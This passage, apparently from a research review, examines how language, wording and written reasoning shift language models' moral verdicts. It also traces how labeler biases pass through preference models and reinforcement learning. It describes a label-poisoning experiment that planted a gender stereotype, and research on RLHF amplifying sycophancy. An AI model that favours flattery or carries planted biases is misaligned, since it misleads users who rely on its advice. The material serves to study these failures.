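|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

An ordinary test would compare only the top-left and bottom-right cells. It would find a 24-point drop but couldn't show which change of language had caused it. Li and colleagues calculate two effects. If Y(s, r) is the share of narrators blamed with the story in language s and the reasoning in language r, then:

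story effect = ½ ( |Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)| )

reasoning effect = ½ ( |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)| )

Changing the story's language moved Ernie's rate by 2.5 points when it reasoned in English and 2.8 when it reasoned in Chinese. Changing the reasoning language moved the rate by 21.2 or 26.5 points, depending on the story's language, so nearly all of the drop came with the change in reasoning language.

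Li and colleagues report that, on the Reddit posts, the reasoning effect averaged 7.2 points across the nine models and the story effect averaged 3.5. The effects were almost the same on the Chinese stories (6.9 and 3.3).

However, the rates they list for the individual models on the Reddit posts give averages of 11.3 and 7.2 under the same formulas. Some of the listed rates are probably wrong. Grok 4's rates move by 19 points when the reasoning language changes, although only 12% of its verdicts flipped, and a net shift can't be larger than the flip rate. Ernie's rates are consistent with the rest of the paper. Li and colleagues also repeated the experiment on eight of the models using Google Translate, and those figures do add up, to 7.8 and 3.4. The table shows them beside the flip rates from the original run:

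| Model | Story effect (points) | Reasoning effect (points) | Flips from story language | Flips from reasoning language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 6.7 | 27.9 | 28% | 32% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 12% | 14% |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.8 | 7.7 | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 21% | 19% |
| GLM 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 16% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS | 2.7 | 2.8 | 20% | 17% |
| Grok 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 15% | 12% |
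| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 13% | 13% |

The two-to-one ratio comes mostly from Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron. For the other five models, the two effects are about the same size, and the medians for all eight are 4.2 and 3.1 points. The ratio doesn't appear in any model's flip rates, and changing either language flipped about 18% of verdicts on average. Reasoning in Chinese tended to make models more lenient, so its flips added up to a shift in one direction. Changing the story's language made some models harsher and others more lenient, with no significant shift overall.

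Some of these flips probably have little to do with language. Each model judged each version only once, at temperature 0, so we don't know how often it would change its verdict on the same text. Any rewriting also flips some verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's trivial edits to English Reddit posts flipped 7.5% of verdicts.

The instruction about reasoning language changed more than the language, too. For example, it told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, which might also lead it to play a Chinese character. Ernie's results on the Chinese stories suggest that this mattered. When told to reason in English about a Chinese story, Ernie never did, yet it blamed the narrator in 43.6% of cases, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. If it reasoned in Chinese both times, the language of its reasoning can't have caused this 12-point gap. Among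 the six models that nearly always reasoned in the requested language, the effect of the reasoning language was 5.2 points and that of the story language was 3.5.

Li and colleagues tried to separate the models' character from the language by telling three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. Over the 30 stories tested, the reported percentages correspond to four fewer flips for Ernie and one fewer each for Qwen and Claude, which is too few to show much. The reasoning was also about a quarter as long in Chinese, counted in characters, and its length may itself affect verdicts.

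### Could bad translation explain it?

Faulty translation can't cause the reasoning effect, because the story stays the same when only the reasoning language changes. It could cause some of the story effect. Li and colleagues had language models translate the stories into natural, colloquial text and adapt them culturally where appropriate. As a result, one Chinese translation moved the story to China by replacing YouTube with Xiaohongshu and text messaging with WeChat. Another made a woman sound lazier by changing "lives at home" to "lies flat" at home, which is slang for giving up on striving.

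Two bilingual members of the research team checked a sample of the translations and judged that they preserved the meaning and moral framing. Google Translate, which was not instructed to adapt anything, gave a similar ratio between the two effects. But with its translations, blame fell by only 2.6 points between the all-English and all-Chinese versions, instead of 5.6. Li and colleagues regard these results as close, and the difference could be due to chance, though its 95% interval (−0.02 to 7.4 points) barely includes zero. The choice of translator may therefore account for part of the leniency in Chinese.

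Costa and colleagues had their dilemmas translated and then translated back to check that nothing had changed. Their crossed design also gives some protection against translation errors. A bad Spanish version of the footbridge dilemma might have made English speakers more willing to push, but it would then have made native Spanish speakers more willing too.

### Why the two effects are different

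Li and colleagues compare their finding with the foreign-language effect in people. The two are somewhat similar, since people also tend to judge wrongdoing less severely in a foreign language. But the human effect depends on which language is foreign to the person. A bilingual usually has the same upbringing and convictions in both languages, but feels or remembers them less strongly in the second.

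Bilingual people may also draw on somewhat different convictions in each language. *The effects of language use on responses in English/East Asian bilingual individuals*, a dissertation that pooled data from 6,693 people, found that bilinguals' answers on culturally relevant tasks depended on the language they used (*g* = 0.27).

A model learns from texts written by many communities rather than having a childhood language in this sense, so its verdicts in Chinese could reflect what Chinese writers tend to approve of. The evidence for this is weak so far. On the Chinese stories, the original annotators' answers put the narrator in the wrong half the time, though that figure may partly reflect how Li and colleagues converted the original multiple-choice questions. All 13 models they tested were more lenient than the annotators in English, and 12 became even more lenient in Chinese, moving further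 from the annotators. The models also weighed considerations such as harm and loyalty in much the same proportions in both languages, while their overall severity changed. Farid and colleagues similarly found that the values linked to a model's verdicts in each language rarely matched those of its speakers.

An experiment with only English and Chinese cannot show whether Chinese in particular makes models more lenient or whether any language other than English would. Adding several more languages would help to answer this.

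### When a different answer is a mistake

A model may reasonably answer differently in different languages if the right answer depends on local custom and the language suggests where the user lives. In Sher and McKenzie's terms, the two versions of the question then carry different information. In one of the Reddit posts, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who have lost their home and are staying with her, to stop showering together. In English, a model blamed her for imposing on guests under stress. In Chinese, it sided with her, partly because shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture. That would be useful advice for a family in Chengdu, but the post doesn't say the family is Chinese, and a Chinese speaker in Toronto might have asked the same question. A model could ask where the family lives, or say that its answer depends on local custom.

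This defence doesn't cover cases like the footbridge, where few people would say that the language of the question affects whether killing the man is right. It also doesn't cover changes caused by the reasoning language alone. If the user and the story stay the same, reasoning in another language gives the model no new information about the case. The exception is when a developer asks for a Chinese point of view, as Li and colleagues' prompt arguably did.

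For a developer collecting labels, the reasoning language is therefore a setting to fix and report, like temperature. The story's language is harder to handle, because correcting every difference between languages could also remove the appropriate ones.

To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how much people's verdicts differ between languages. None of these experiments gave people and models the same stories in both languages. UniMoral comes closest because its answers came from speakers of each language, but they were different people, so their disagreements mix the effect of language with differences between communities. Researchers could separate these effects by giving bilinguals each story in a randomly chosen language and giving the same stories to people who speak only one of the two.

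## Whether thinking longer makes judgments steadier

In Huang's experiments, written reasoning sharply reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias toward "no" but left Claude Sonnet 4.6's unchanged. The expectation that reasoning should help comes from *dual-process theory* in psychology, which holds that people reach judgments through a fast, automatic and often emotional process and a slow, effortful one that can correct it.

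In the disease problem, "400 people will die" is immediately alarming, but it takes a little arithmetic to notice that 200 of the 600 will live. If the quick reaction causes the framing effect, the theory predicts that wording will matter less to people who think for longer and more to people in a hurry.

The theory also has a moral version, in which slow thought favours saving the most people and fast thought favours rules such as the ban on killing. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) describe and criticise it in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*. This version predicts which verdict people reach, so tests of it are only indirect evidence about steadiness. Someone could change their verdict after long thought and still be just as sensitive to wording.

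### Philosophers told to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the prediction about framing in the larger of their two studies. They told a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to "different ways of describing the case". These participants had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before they could answer, and could then take as long as they liked. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the other participants. On the first disease-type problem, they typically spent 77 seconds, compared with 45 for the others.

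Telling people to reflect changed their judgments. Of those told to reflect, 39% gave both trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% of those who weren't. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection weakened the effect of order or wording. Their sample was large enough that they would almost certainly have detected a cut of about a third in the framing effect, say from 54 points to 37, but they could have missed a smaller one.

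Specialists in ethics were no less affected by the order of the cases than other philosophers. When Switch came first, 26% of the specialists rated the two trolley cases alike, compared with 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, especially as Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared many subgroups, but it gives no reason to think that years of thinking about such cases make judgments less sensitive to order.

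### Explaining a choice

Having to explain a choice should also make people think harder about it. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 365 students up to seven problems, each in one of two wordings, and asked half the students to justify every answer. The problems included the disease problem, a choice of cancer treatment and the fairness of a pay cut. Wording affected the answers to all seven.

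Justifying a choice did not reliably reduce the effect of wording on any of the problems. It had a clear influence only on the cancer problem, where the wording (survival or mortality rates) affected students who explained their choice but not those who didn't, the opposite of the prediction. This was the only significant result among 28 tests, about as many as chance would produce.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In one that LeBoeuf and Shafir review, asking people to justify their choices weakened the framing effect only when they had to think about the problem for 50 minutes, and even then an 18-point gap remained in the disease problem. Another researcher found that asking for justification removed the effect in one study but not in a second.

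LeBoeuf and Shafir's second experiment may explain why thinking so often fails to help. They showed 292 students both wordings of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart and with the programs renamed, and 28% switched programs between the two. This is one of the few available human flip rates for a change of wording, but the experiment did not measure how often people change their answer when the wording stays the same.

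Of the students, 21% switched in the expected direction and 7% in the other, a net shift of 14 points. The gap between the groups' first answers was 32 points. Seeing both wordings therefore cut the framing effect by more than half, probably because many students remembered the first problem and tried to be consistent.

The students also filled in a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking. Those who scored high were more consistent across the two wordings than those who scored low (79% against 65%), but their first answers depended on the wording just as much. In an earlier study by other researchers, which put a week between the two wordings, enjoying thinking made no difference to consistency.

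### Answering in a hurry

Studies of time pressure test whether thinking less makes choices more sensitive to wording. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, had 40 students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. A student who started with 60 points might see the sure option as "keep 15 points" or "lose 45 points". Wording mattered more when the students had only one second to choose. *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* reports the same finding, but it also describes earlier research suggesting that framing effects grow during deliberation.

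Roberts and colleagues tracked the students' eyes and found a simpler explanation than a conflict between emotion and reason. With one second to choose, the students looked first at the cues that predicted a reward and often ran out of time before seeing the rest. This suggests that more time would help mainly by letting people finish reading. A language model has processed the whole prompt before it starts to answer, so extra reasoning would not give it this benefit.

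Experiments on moral dilemmas mostly test the moral version of the theory, and their results conflict:

- *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* compared 543 people who answered under time pressure with 559 who had to wait. They chose to sacrifice one person to save several in 48.6% and 45.3% of the dilemmas respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.
- Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 Japanese undergraduates about the trolley problem. The share who would sacrifice one person fell from 52.9% for intuitive answers to 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after a group discussion, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

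Quinlan and Cohen object to how such studies interpret answers. Researchers attribute a decision to sacrifice one person to slow, calculating thought, but they would also classify random or mistaken answers this way at least half the time. Quinlan and Cohen argue that the method assumes the theory it is meant to test.

*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) varied its dilemmas so that acting was sometimes the choice that followed moral rules and sometimes not. This made it possible to estimate a general preference for doing nothing, which is close to omission bias. In three experiments, people who thought about their reasons followed moral rules more closely than people who relied on gut feelings, but thinking about reasons had no reproducible effect on the preference for doing nothing.

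Haste and distraction may strengthen the preference for inaction. Ng and colleagues mention two studies in which people who had to memorise something difficult while judging favoured inaction more. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* raises the possibility that people short of time simply say "no" to hard dilemmas, which in most such experiments means doing nothing.

### Models that say "no" twice

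Lee and colleagues tested whether prompts that make models reason first reduce omission bias. In one of the 218 paired scenarios in their OMIT benchmark, a friend either waits for your word before putting an injured deer down or will do it unless you stop them. There are four possible pairs of answers:

| "Will you have your friend put the deer down?" | "Will you stop your friend?" | What happens to the deer | Lee and colleagues' label |
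|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly both times | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Goes on suffering both times | Consistent |
| No | No | Suffers in the first version, dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first version, suffers in the second | Action bias |

A model that answers "no" to both wordings chooses opposite outcomes for the deer, so it can't be following a settled view about the deer. As before, a yes–no bias would produce the same answers.

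The scenarios come from the ambiguous half of Scherrer and colleagues' survey. To find the hardest ones, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the scenarios on which at least two of them consistently wanted opposite outcomes. On average, models said "no" twice in 30% of these scenarios, compared with 17% in a random sample of the whole collection. The benchmark's rates therefore apply to unusually contested cases.

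Across the eight main models, the omission rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones in the same family. For example, the rate for Llama 3.1 was 11.0% with 70 billion parameters and 49.1% with 8 billion. Lee and colleagues tested five other models, whose rates ranged from 6.0% for GPT-4o to 25.2% for GLM-4.6.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's 6.3% omission rate understates how often it contradicted itself. It also said "yes" twice in 22.7% of the scenarios, so it contradicted itself in 29% overall. Llama 3.1 70B had a higher omission rate but contradicted itself in only 16%.

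### Four ways of making a model think first

Lee and colleagues tried four prompts that made the models reason before their final answer. Each row of the table averages the results over the eight models. The last column shows the models' net lean toward inaction in percentage points, calculated as the share of "no" pairs minus the share of "yes" pairs.

| Prompt | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Consistent | Net lean |
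|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% | 24 |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% | 0 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% | 10 |
| Give a tentative answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% | 35 |
| Give a tentative answer, imagine the version with the opposite default, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% | 55 |

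Two of the prompts helped and two made things worse. Asking the models to imagine the opposite default raised the omission rate of all eight, with Gemini 2.0 Flash's rising from 6% to 68%. Step-by-step thinking halved the average omission rate and reduced the net lean to zero, but the models still contradicted themselves in 28% of the scenarios.

A lower omission rate can hide a new bias toward acting. A model with no views that answers "no" to every question with 70% probability will say "no" twice in 49% of the pairs, say "yes" twice in 9%, and look consistent in 42%. If a new prompt lowers that probability to 30%, the omission rate falls from 49% to 9%, but the model says "yes" twice in 49% of the pairs and still looks consistent in 42%.

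Step-by-step thinking lowered Llama 3.1 70B's omission rate from 11.0% to 8.7%, but it raised the share of scenarios in which the model answered "yes" twice from 4.6% to 16.5%, and consistency fell by ten points. Gemma 3 27B's omission rate fell by 26 points, but a 19-point rise in action bias offset most of that drop.

Step-by-step thinking improved consistency in seven of the eight models. Leaving out Llama 3.1 8B, average consistency was 76% for the prompt that asked for a moral principle, 74% for step-by-step thinking and 66% for direct answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" twice in 90% of the scenarios when given the principle prompt.

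Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to models reasoning from moral principles before they commit to an answer. They tested this on 517 cases in which a model had said "no" twice when answering directly. After step-by-step thinking, 52% of these became consistent, 34% stayed the same and 14% changed to "yes" twice (action bias). The written reasoning used the language of moral principles in 61% of the cases that became consistent, 62% of those that changed to action bias and 45% of those that stayed the same. Using this language was therefore associated with changing an answer, whether or not the change was an improvement.

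### Spending more tokens on reasoning

These prompts changed the kind of reasoning the models did. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tried to change the amount, using models whose reasoning a developer can limit to a set number of tokens. The experiment used 12,350 calls to seven models and 30 short scenarios from an existing benchmark of managerial decisions. The scenarios tested six biases, with five scenarios for each, including framing and *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself.

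Each scenario had a plain version and a version containing the bias-inducing detail. A model answered each version ten times on a numbered scale, and Kraishan compared the averages:

s = k (mean answer with the detail − mean answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

Here k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive s means a shift in the direction people usually take. A score of zero means the detail had no effect, and a score of 1 or −1 means it moved the answer across the whole scale.

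Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning. Ignoring direction, their scores were 0.03 further from zero on average, with an interval from −0.01 to +0.07. To see whether more reasoning would help, Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens and recorded how many the models actually used:

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
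|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

As in Huang's experiments, the requested setting had little effect on how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about the same small number of tokens at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 still reasoned when the limit was zero, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit on 79% of calls.

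Kraishan compared bias with the number of tokens used and found no reliable fall in bias as token use increased in any model. The evidence is strongest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the largest difference in token use between no reasoning and the most reasoning. Across that range, the results rule out a fall in bias of more than about 0.03, compared with typical scores of 0.24 to 0.30. Bias rose slightly for GPT-5.1, but this effectively compares about 120 tokens of reasoning with none.

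Anchoring affected the models as it does people, but the framing scenarios moved all seven models in the opposite direction from people, with an average score of −0.34. Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational-looking answers may have overcorrected them. A mistake in handling answer scales that are reversed in one version could also have shifted every model's score the same way, and more reasoning would not reduce that kind of shift. The experiment is only weak evidence about moral judgments, because it used five scenarios per bias and none was chosen as a moral dilemma.

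### Why the extra thought may not help

One possible reason is that a model's reasoning justifies the answer it was already leaning toward. Lee and colleagues' results fit this, because both of the harmful prompts began by asking for a tentative answer and neither of the helpful ones did. But the prompts also differed in other ways, and Lee and colleagues didn't directly test the same steps with and without the tentative answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's reasoning traces also fit, since the models often took a side before weighing both people's positions. Kraishan cites earlier experiments in which hints in the prompt changed models' answers, but the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than half the time.

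Moral reasoning may be especially good at justifying whatever answer comes first, because it can draw on so many principles. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral questions in four steps, and had another model divide 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much each step relied on them. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of moves from one step to the next. This probably exaggerates how much the models changed their approach, because the leading theory most often received only about 35 points, so a small change in emphasis could replace it, and because the models had to consider several perspectives in one step. The experiment didn't test whether rewording a question would lead a model to different principles.

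Another possible reason is that the model reasons about each form separately, starting from the words it was given. If it first restated the choice in neutral terms, such as whether the deer should die quickly or go on suffering, the two versions would become the same question. LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that people do this automatically when they understand a sentence or judge the shape of an object, but often not when they make a choice. The principle prompt encourages it by telling models to set the yes–no question aside and state their position on the situation. The prompt's modest success is some evidence for the idea, but it asks for a general principle, which is vaguer than a preferred outcome.

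The remaining explanation is that nothing makes the model compare the two forms. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested this in people and found that showing both wordings to the same person made answers more consistent. The closest test in models is the prompt that asked them to imagine the opposite default, which made the inconsistency worse. But that prompt didn't show them the other version, and they may have imagined it wrongly or confused the two questions. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Kraishan gave a model both forms together and asked it to reconcile its answers.

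A developer could easily show a model both wordings of each case when collecting labels, but consistent answers wouldn't prove that it worked. The students in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment became more consistent partly by sticking to whatever the first wording had led them to choose, and a model might do the same. To check, the developer would have to put one wording first in half the cases and the other first in the rest, then compare the verdicts. If the two halves differ, the framing effect is still there but harder to see.

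## How a labeler's bias passes into a trained model

A framing effect in a labeler's verdicts affects another model trained on them. The preference labels used in chat training are one possible source of the omission and yes–no biases that Cheung and colleagues found. Labels go through two more stages of learning before they affect a chatbot's advice, and each stage can shrink or enlarge a bias.

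### From two answers to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell her sister that the sister's husband is hiding a debt. AI feedback on such a question works in four steps:

1. A model writes two answers. One advises telling the sister, and the other advises staying out of it.
2. A model labeler reads the question, a written principle (such as "choose the less harmful answer") and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). Its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label, for example 60% for staying out of it.
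3. A preference model trains on many thousands of these labels until it can give any single answer a score.
4. The chatbot in training writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used this method at Anthropic to train a model to be harmless without any human labels for harm. The labeler compared 182,831 pairs of answers, and people supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each label, because this gave a more robust preference model than using a single principle. If the wording of one principle biases labels toward caution and the wording of another biases them away from it, the biases partly cancel. A bias shared by all 16 principles would remain, and many of the principles were quite similar.

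A later Anthropic paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), compared principles aimed at five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, with the general instruction to do what is best for humanity. The preference model trained with the general instruction was slightly worse at discouraging those traits. The content of the principles therefore affects the preference model, as developers intend. A test of wording sensitivity would instead compare models trained with two paraphrases of the same principle.

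In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback for training models to summarise text and hold conversations. They gave the AI labeler either a short instruction that essentially asked which answer was better or a detailed one like those that human raters receive. The choice of instruction changed the labeler's rate of agreement with people by at most 1.3 percentage points.

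Small differences of this kind can still matter after training. The same team trained one summarising model on labels from the short prompt and another on labels from the detailed prompt, which also asked the labeler to reason first. People clearly preferred the second model's summaries, even though its preference model matched human choices less often (74.2% against 77.9%). This is only indirect evidence about moral labels, since the task was summarising and the prompts differed in more than wording. But it shows that a developer can't judge the effect of a labeler's prompt from the preference model alone.

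### Which biases get through

The preference model's input is the question and an answer, without the principle, the printed order of the two answers or the tags (A) and (B). A labeler's bias can therefore pass into the model only if it favours some feature of the answers themselves, such as advice to do nothing.

Position effects usually fail this test. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that their largest labeler chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. Their smallest did so for 56%, nearly always the second. They had every pair labeled in both orders and averaged the results. In Constitutional AI, both answers came from the same model, so which one appeared as (A) was presumably arbitrary. A position effect would then have added errors without favouring either kind of advice.

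The position effect becomes a moral bias if the order of the options is correlated with their content. Suppose a developer always printed "stay out of it" first, and the largest of Google's labelers had no preference between the two kinds of advice. Based on the figures above, it would choose "stay out of it" about 58% of the time. Shuffling the order would bring this back to 50%.

### Random error and directional bias

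Preference models commonly use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which ties the chance of preferring one answer to the gap between two scores:

chance of preferring X to Y = σ(score of X − score of Y)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Solving the formula for the score gap gives ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of labels that prefer X. The table shows what a preference model would learn from a very large number of labels.

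| Labels | Share preferring X | Score gap in favour of X |
|---|---|---|
| A real preference for X | 70% | 0.85 |
| The same, with 10% of labels flipped at random | 66% | 0.66 |
| No preference | 50% | 0 |
| The same, with 10% of labels flipped at random | 50% | 0 |
| No preference, with a wording that favours X | 60% | 0.41 |

Flipping 10% of labels at random reduces a 70% preference to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. This weakens the preference but doesn't reverse it, and an even split stays even. Biased wording that multiplies the odds of choosing one side by 1.5 adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41, to that side's score in the preference model. Collecting more labels with the same wording makes the estimate of that score more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

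When the labeler in Constitutional AI reasoned before choosing between two responses, it put nearly all its probability on one of them, and the model trained on those labels learned to give extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore moved all of these labels into the range from 40% to 60%, which made the largest score gap a label could train toward also 0.41. This limited the influence of any one label, but it also gave a label decided by the wording as much weight as a label on an obvious wrong.

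### What reinforcement learning does to a small gap

Developers usually reward a model for high scores while penalising it for moving far from its starting point. If training reaches the ideal solution to this problem, the chance of each answer is:

new chance ∝ starting chance × exp(score / β)

A smaller β weakens the penalty and lets the model change more. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.41, the odds of the model picking the favoured answer become 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the model picks that answer 60% of the time, which copies the labeler's bias exactly. The figure rises to 88% at β = 0.2 and 98% at β = 0.1.

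The starting point matters as well:

| Starting chance of the favoured answer | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to analyse sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They note that a model already confident in its answer changes little. The table suggests that when β is small, the confidence has to be extreme for this to hold, since a model that gives an answer only 1% of the time can end up giving it 37% of the time.

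Biased wording changes a trained model's advice most on close moral questions. If labelers would prefer telling the sister 55% of the time under neutral wording, a model trained at β = 0.2 would advise telling her 73% of the time. Wording that shifts the log-odds by 0.41 toward not telling her would lower the labelers' preference to 45% and the model's advice to 26%. If the labelers' preference under neutral wording were 70%, the model would still advise telling her 90% of the time after the same shift.

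These calculations are illustrative. In real training, developers stop before the ideal solution, the preference model fits its labels imperfectly, and answers differ in many respects at once. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common only if it correlates positively with the reward (more exactly, with exp(score/β)) across the answers the model would otherwise give. A bias toward inaction could therefore fade if the answers that advise inaction were also badly written.

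However, the values of β above are not unusually small. Lee, Phatale and colleagues used a setting that corresponds to about 0.05 in this formula, which would move a 50/50 choice with a gap of 0.41 to more than 99.9% if training ran to the end. Bai and colleagues saw something similar in practice when they trained models for too long. The models became overly harsh and added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to harmful prompts.

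Some developers skip reinforcement learning and keep the highest-scoring of several answers. This *best-of-N* selection depends only on how the answers rank. If two kinds of advice are equally common and equally good except for a bonus on one, the best of four answers will be the favoured kind 94% of the time, however small the bonus is. Other differences in quality would weaken this effect.

### Repeated rounds

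A trained model may go on to supply the starting point, or the labels, for the next one. A simple equation describes what happens to its bias:

b(t+1) = a·b(t) + c

b(t) is the model's bias after round t, measured as a score gap, c is the bias that each round adds, and a is the fraction of the old bias that carries over. If a is between 0 and 1, the bias settles at c/(1−a). If a is 1, the bias grows by c every round, and if a is larger, it grows by more each round. In the table, the model starts unbiased and c is 0.4.

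| Carry-over (a) | Favoured answer after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 67% | 68% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 75% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 60% | 77% | 88% | Approaches 100% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 87% | 99% | Approaches 100% |

A bias that settles can still be severe, as the row for 0.9 shows.

The value of a depends on how the developer connects the rounds. If the same labeler judges every round, a is 0 when the penalty ties each new model to the original, because each round starts afresh, and 1 when it ties each model to its predecessor. If the penalty ties every model to the original but the newest model becomes the labeler, a depends on k, the fraction of the lean in that model's advice that also appears in its labels. In the idealised formula, a is k/β, so at β = 0.2 the bias grows without limit once k exceeds 0.2.

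Nobody seems to have measured *a* for moral wording. Lee, Phatale and colleagues describe periodically training a new preference model on the latest model's answers, but call this time-consuming. They also had a model score its own starting version's answers directly, without training a preference model. People preferred the resulting model to the starting one 66% of the time, which shows that it improved overall but is little evidence about any bias it acquired. To estimate *a*, researchers would need to ask the model the same reworded questions after each round. They would also need to distinguish its advice from its labeling, which matters most when a model trains on its own moral judgments.

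### Recent evidence of inheritance

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that planted a bias in the labels. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had models recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They then switched some of the preference labels toward the gender stereotype. Switching a fifth of the labels that went against the stereotype would turn an even split into 60–40 in its favor, while flipping a fifth of all labels at random would leave the split even.

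Models that learned from an ordinary preference model made more stereotyped job recommendations as the planted bias grew. Their film recommendations also became more stereotyped, although the biased labels included no films. This raises the concern that a wording effect could also spread beyond the questions that caused it.

The same researchers tested an alternative score, a weighted sum of separate criteria. They converted Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used the 89 that varied in their experiments. One criterion measured whether men and women were treated unequally but not which group benefited, so the score could capture little of the planted preference for stereotypes. Models trained on this score hardly changed as the bias grew.

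The researchers also used the criteria to find a bias that nobody had planted. Three open-weight models each ranked answers using the constitution, and the researchers identified which criteria predicted the rankings. Sycophancy had a positive weight for Google's Gemma 3 12B, even though the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. A labeler can therefore reward behaviour that its written principles discourage. However, the positive weight might partly reflect something else, such as warmth, because the 89 criteria overlap.

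Gaebler and colleagues tested whether the weight mattered by raising the penalty on sycophancy and retraining the models. They asked each model to rate the same piece of writing after a user said they liked it and after a user said they disliked it. The gap between the two ratings, a framing effect, shrank substantially in all three models, including on a type of writing left out of training, but some of it remained.

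Written criteria also leave room for the labeler's own habits. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on medical questions with the same scoring rubrics, changing only the judge, the model that applied the rubrics. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on a medical benchmark, up from 0.257 before training, so the gap between the best and worst results was about as large as the smallest gain from training. On a subset of the questions, the average answer grew from 1,610 characters to about 3,000 with one judge and 4,700 with another. With the second judge, 97% of answers reached 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training.

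A judge's mild preference for long answers could produce this through the mechanism above, though the experiment didn't isolate that preference. Averaging two judges' scores did no better than using the better judge alone. Ignoring the answers they disagreed on most did slightly better. That filter would not catch a wording bias that both judges share, because they would agree.

Labelers can also pick up a bias from the examples in their own prompts. Both Anthropic teams gave their labelers worked examples of the task. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, varied the verdicts in four such examples while keeping the answers under judgment the same. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos were correct:

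| Verdicts in the four examples | Answers accepted, first test | Answers accepted, second test |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes", three "no" | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each (average of two sets) | 55.3% | 63.8% |
| Three "yes", one "no" | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Examples with mostly "yes" answers raised acceptance by 20 to 30 points, but examples with mostly "no" answers did not lower it. There was only one set of each kind, and the "yes" set also contained a different mix of questions. A second test with a single example showed a smaller effect in the same direction.

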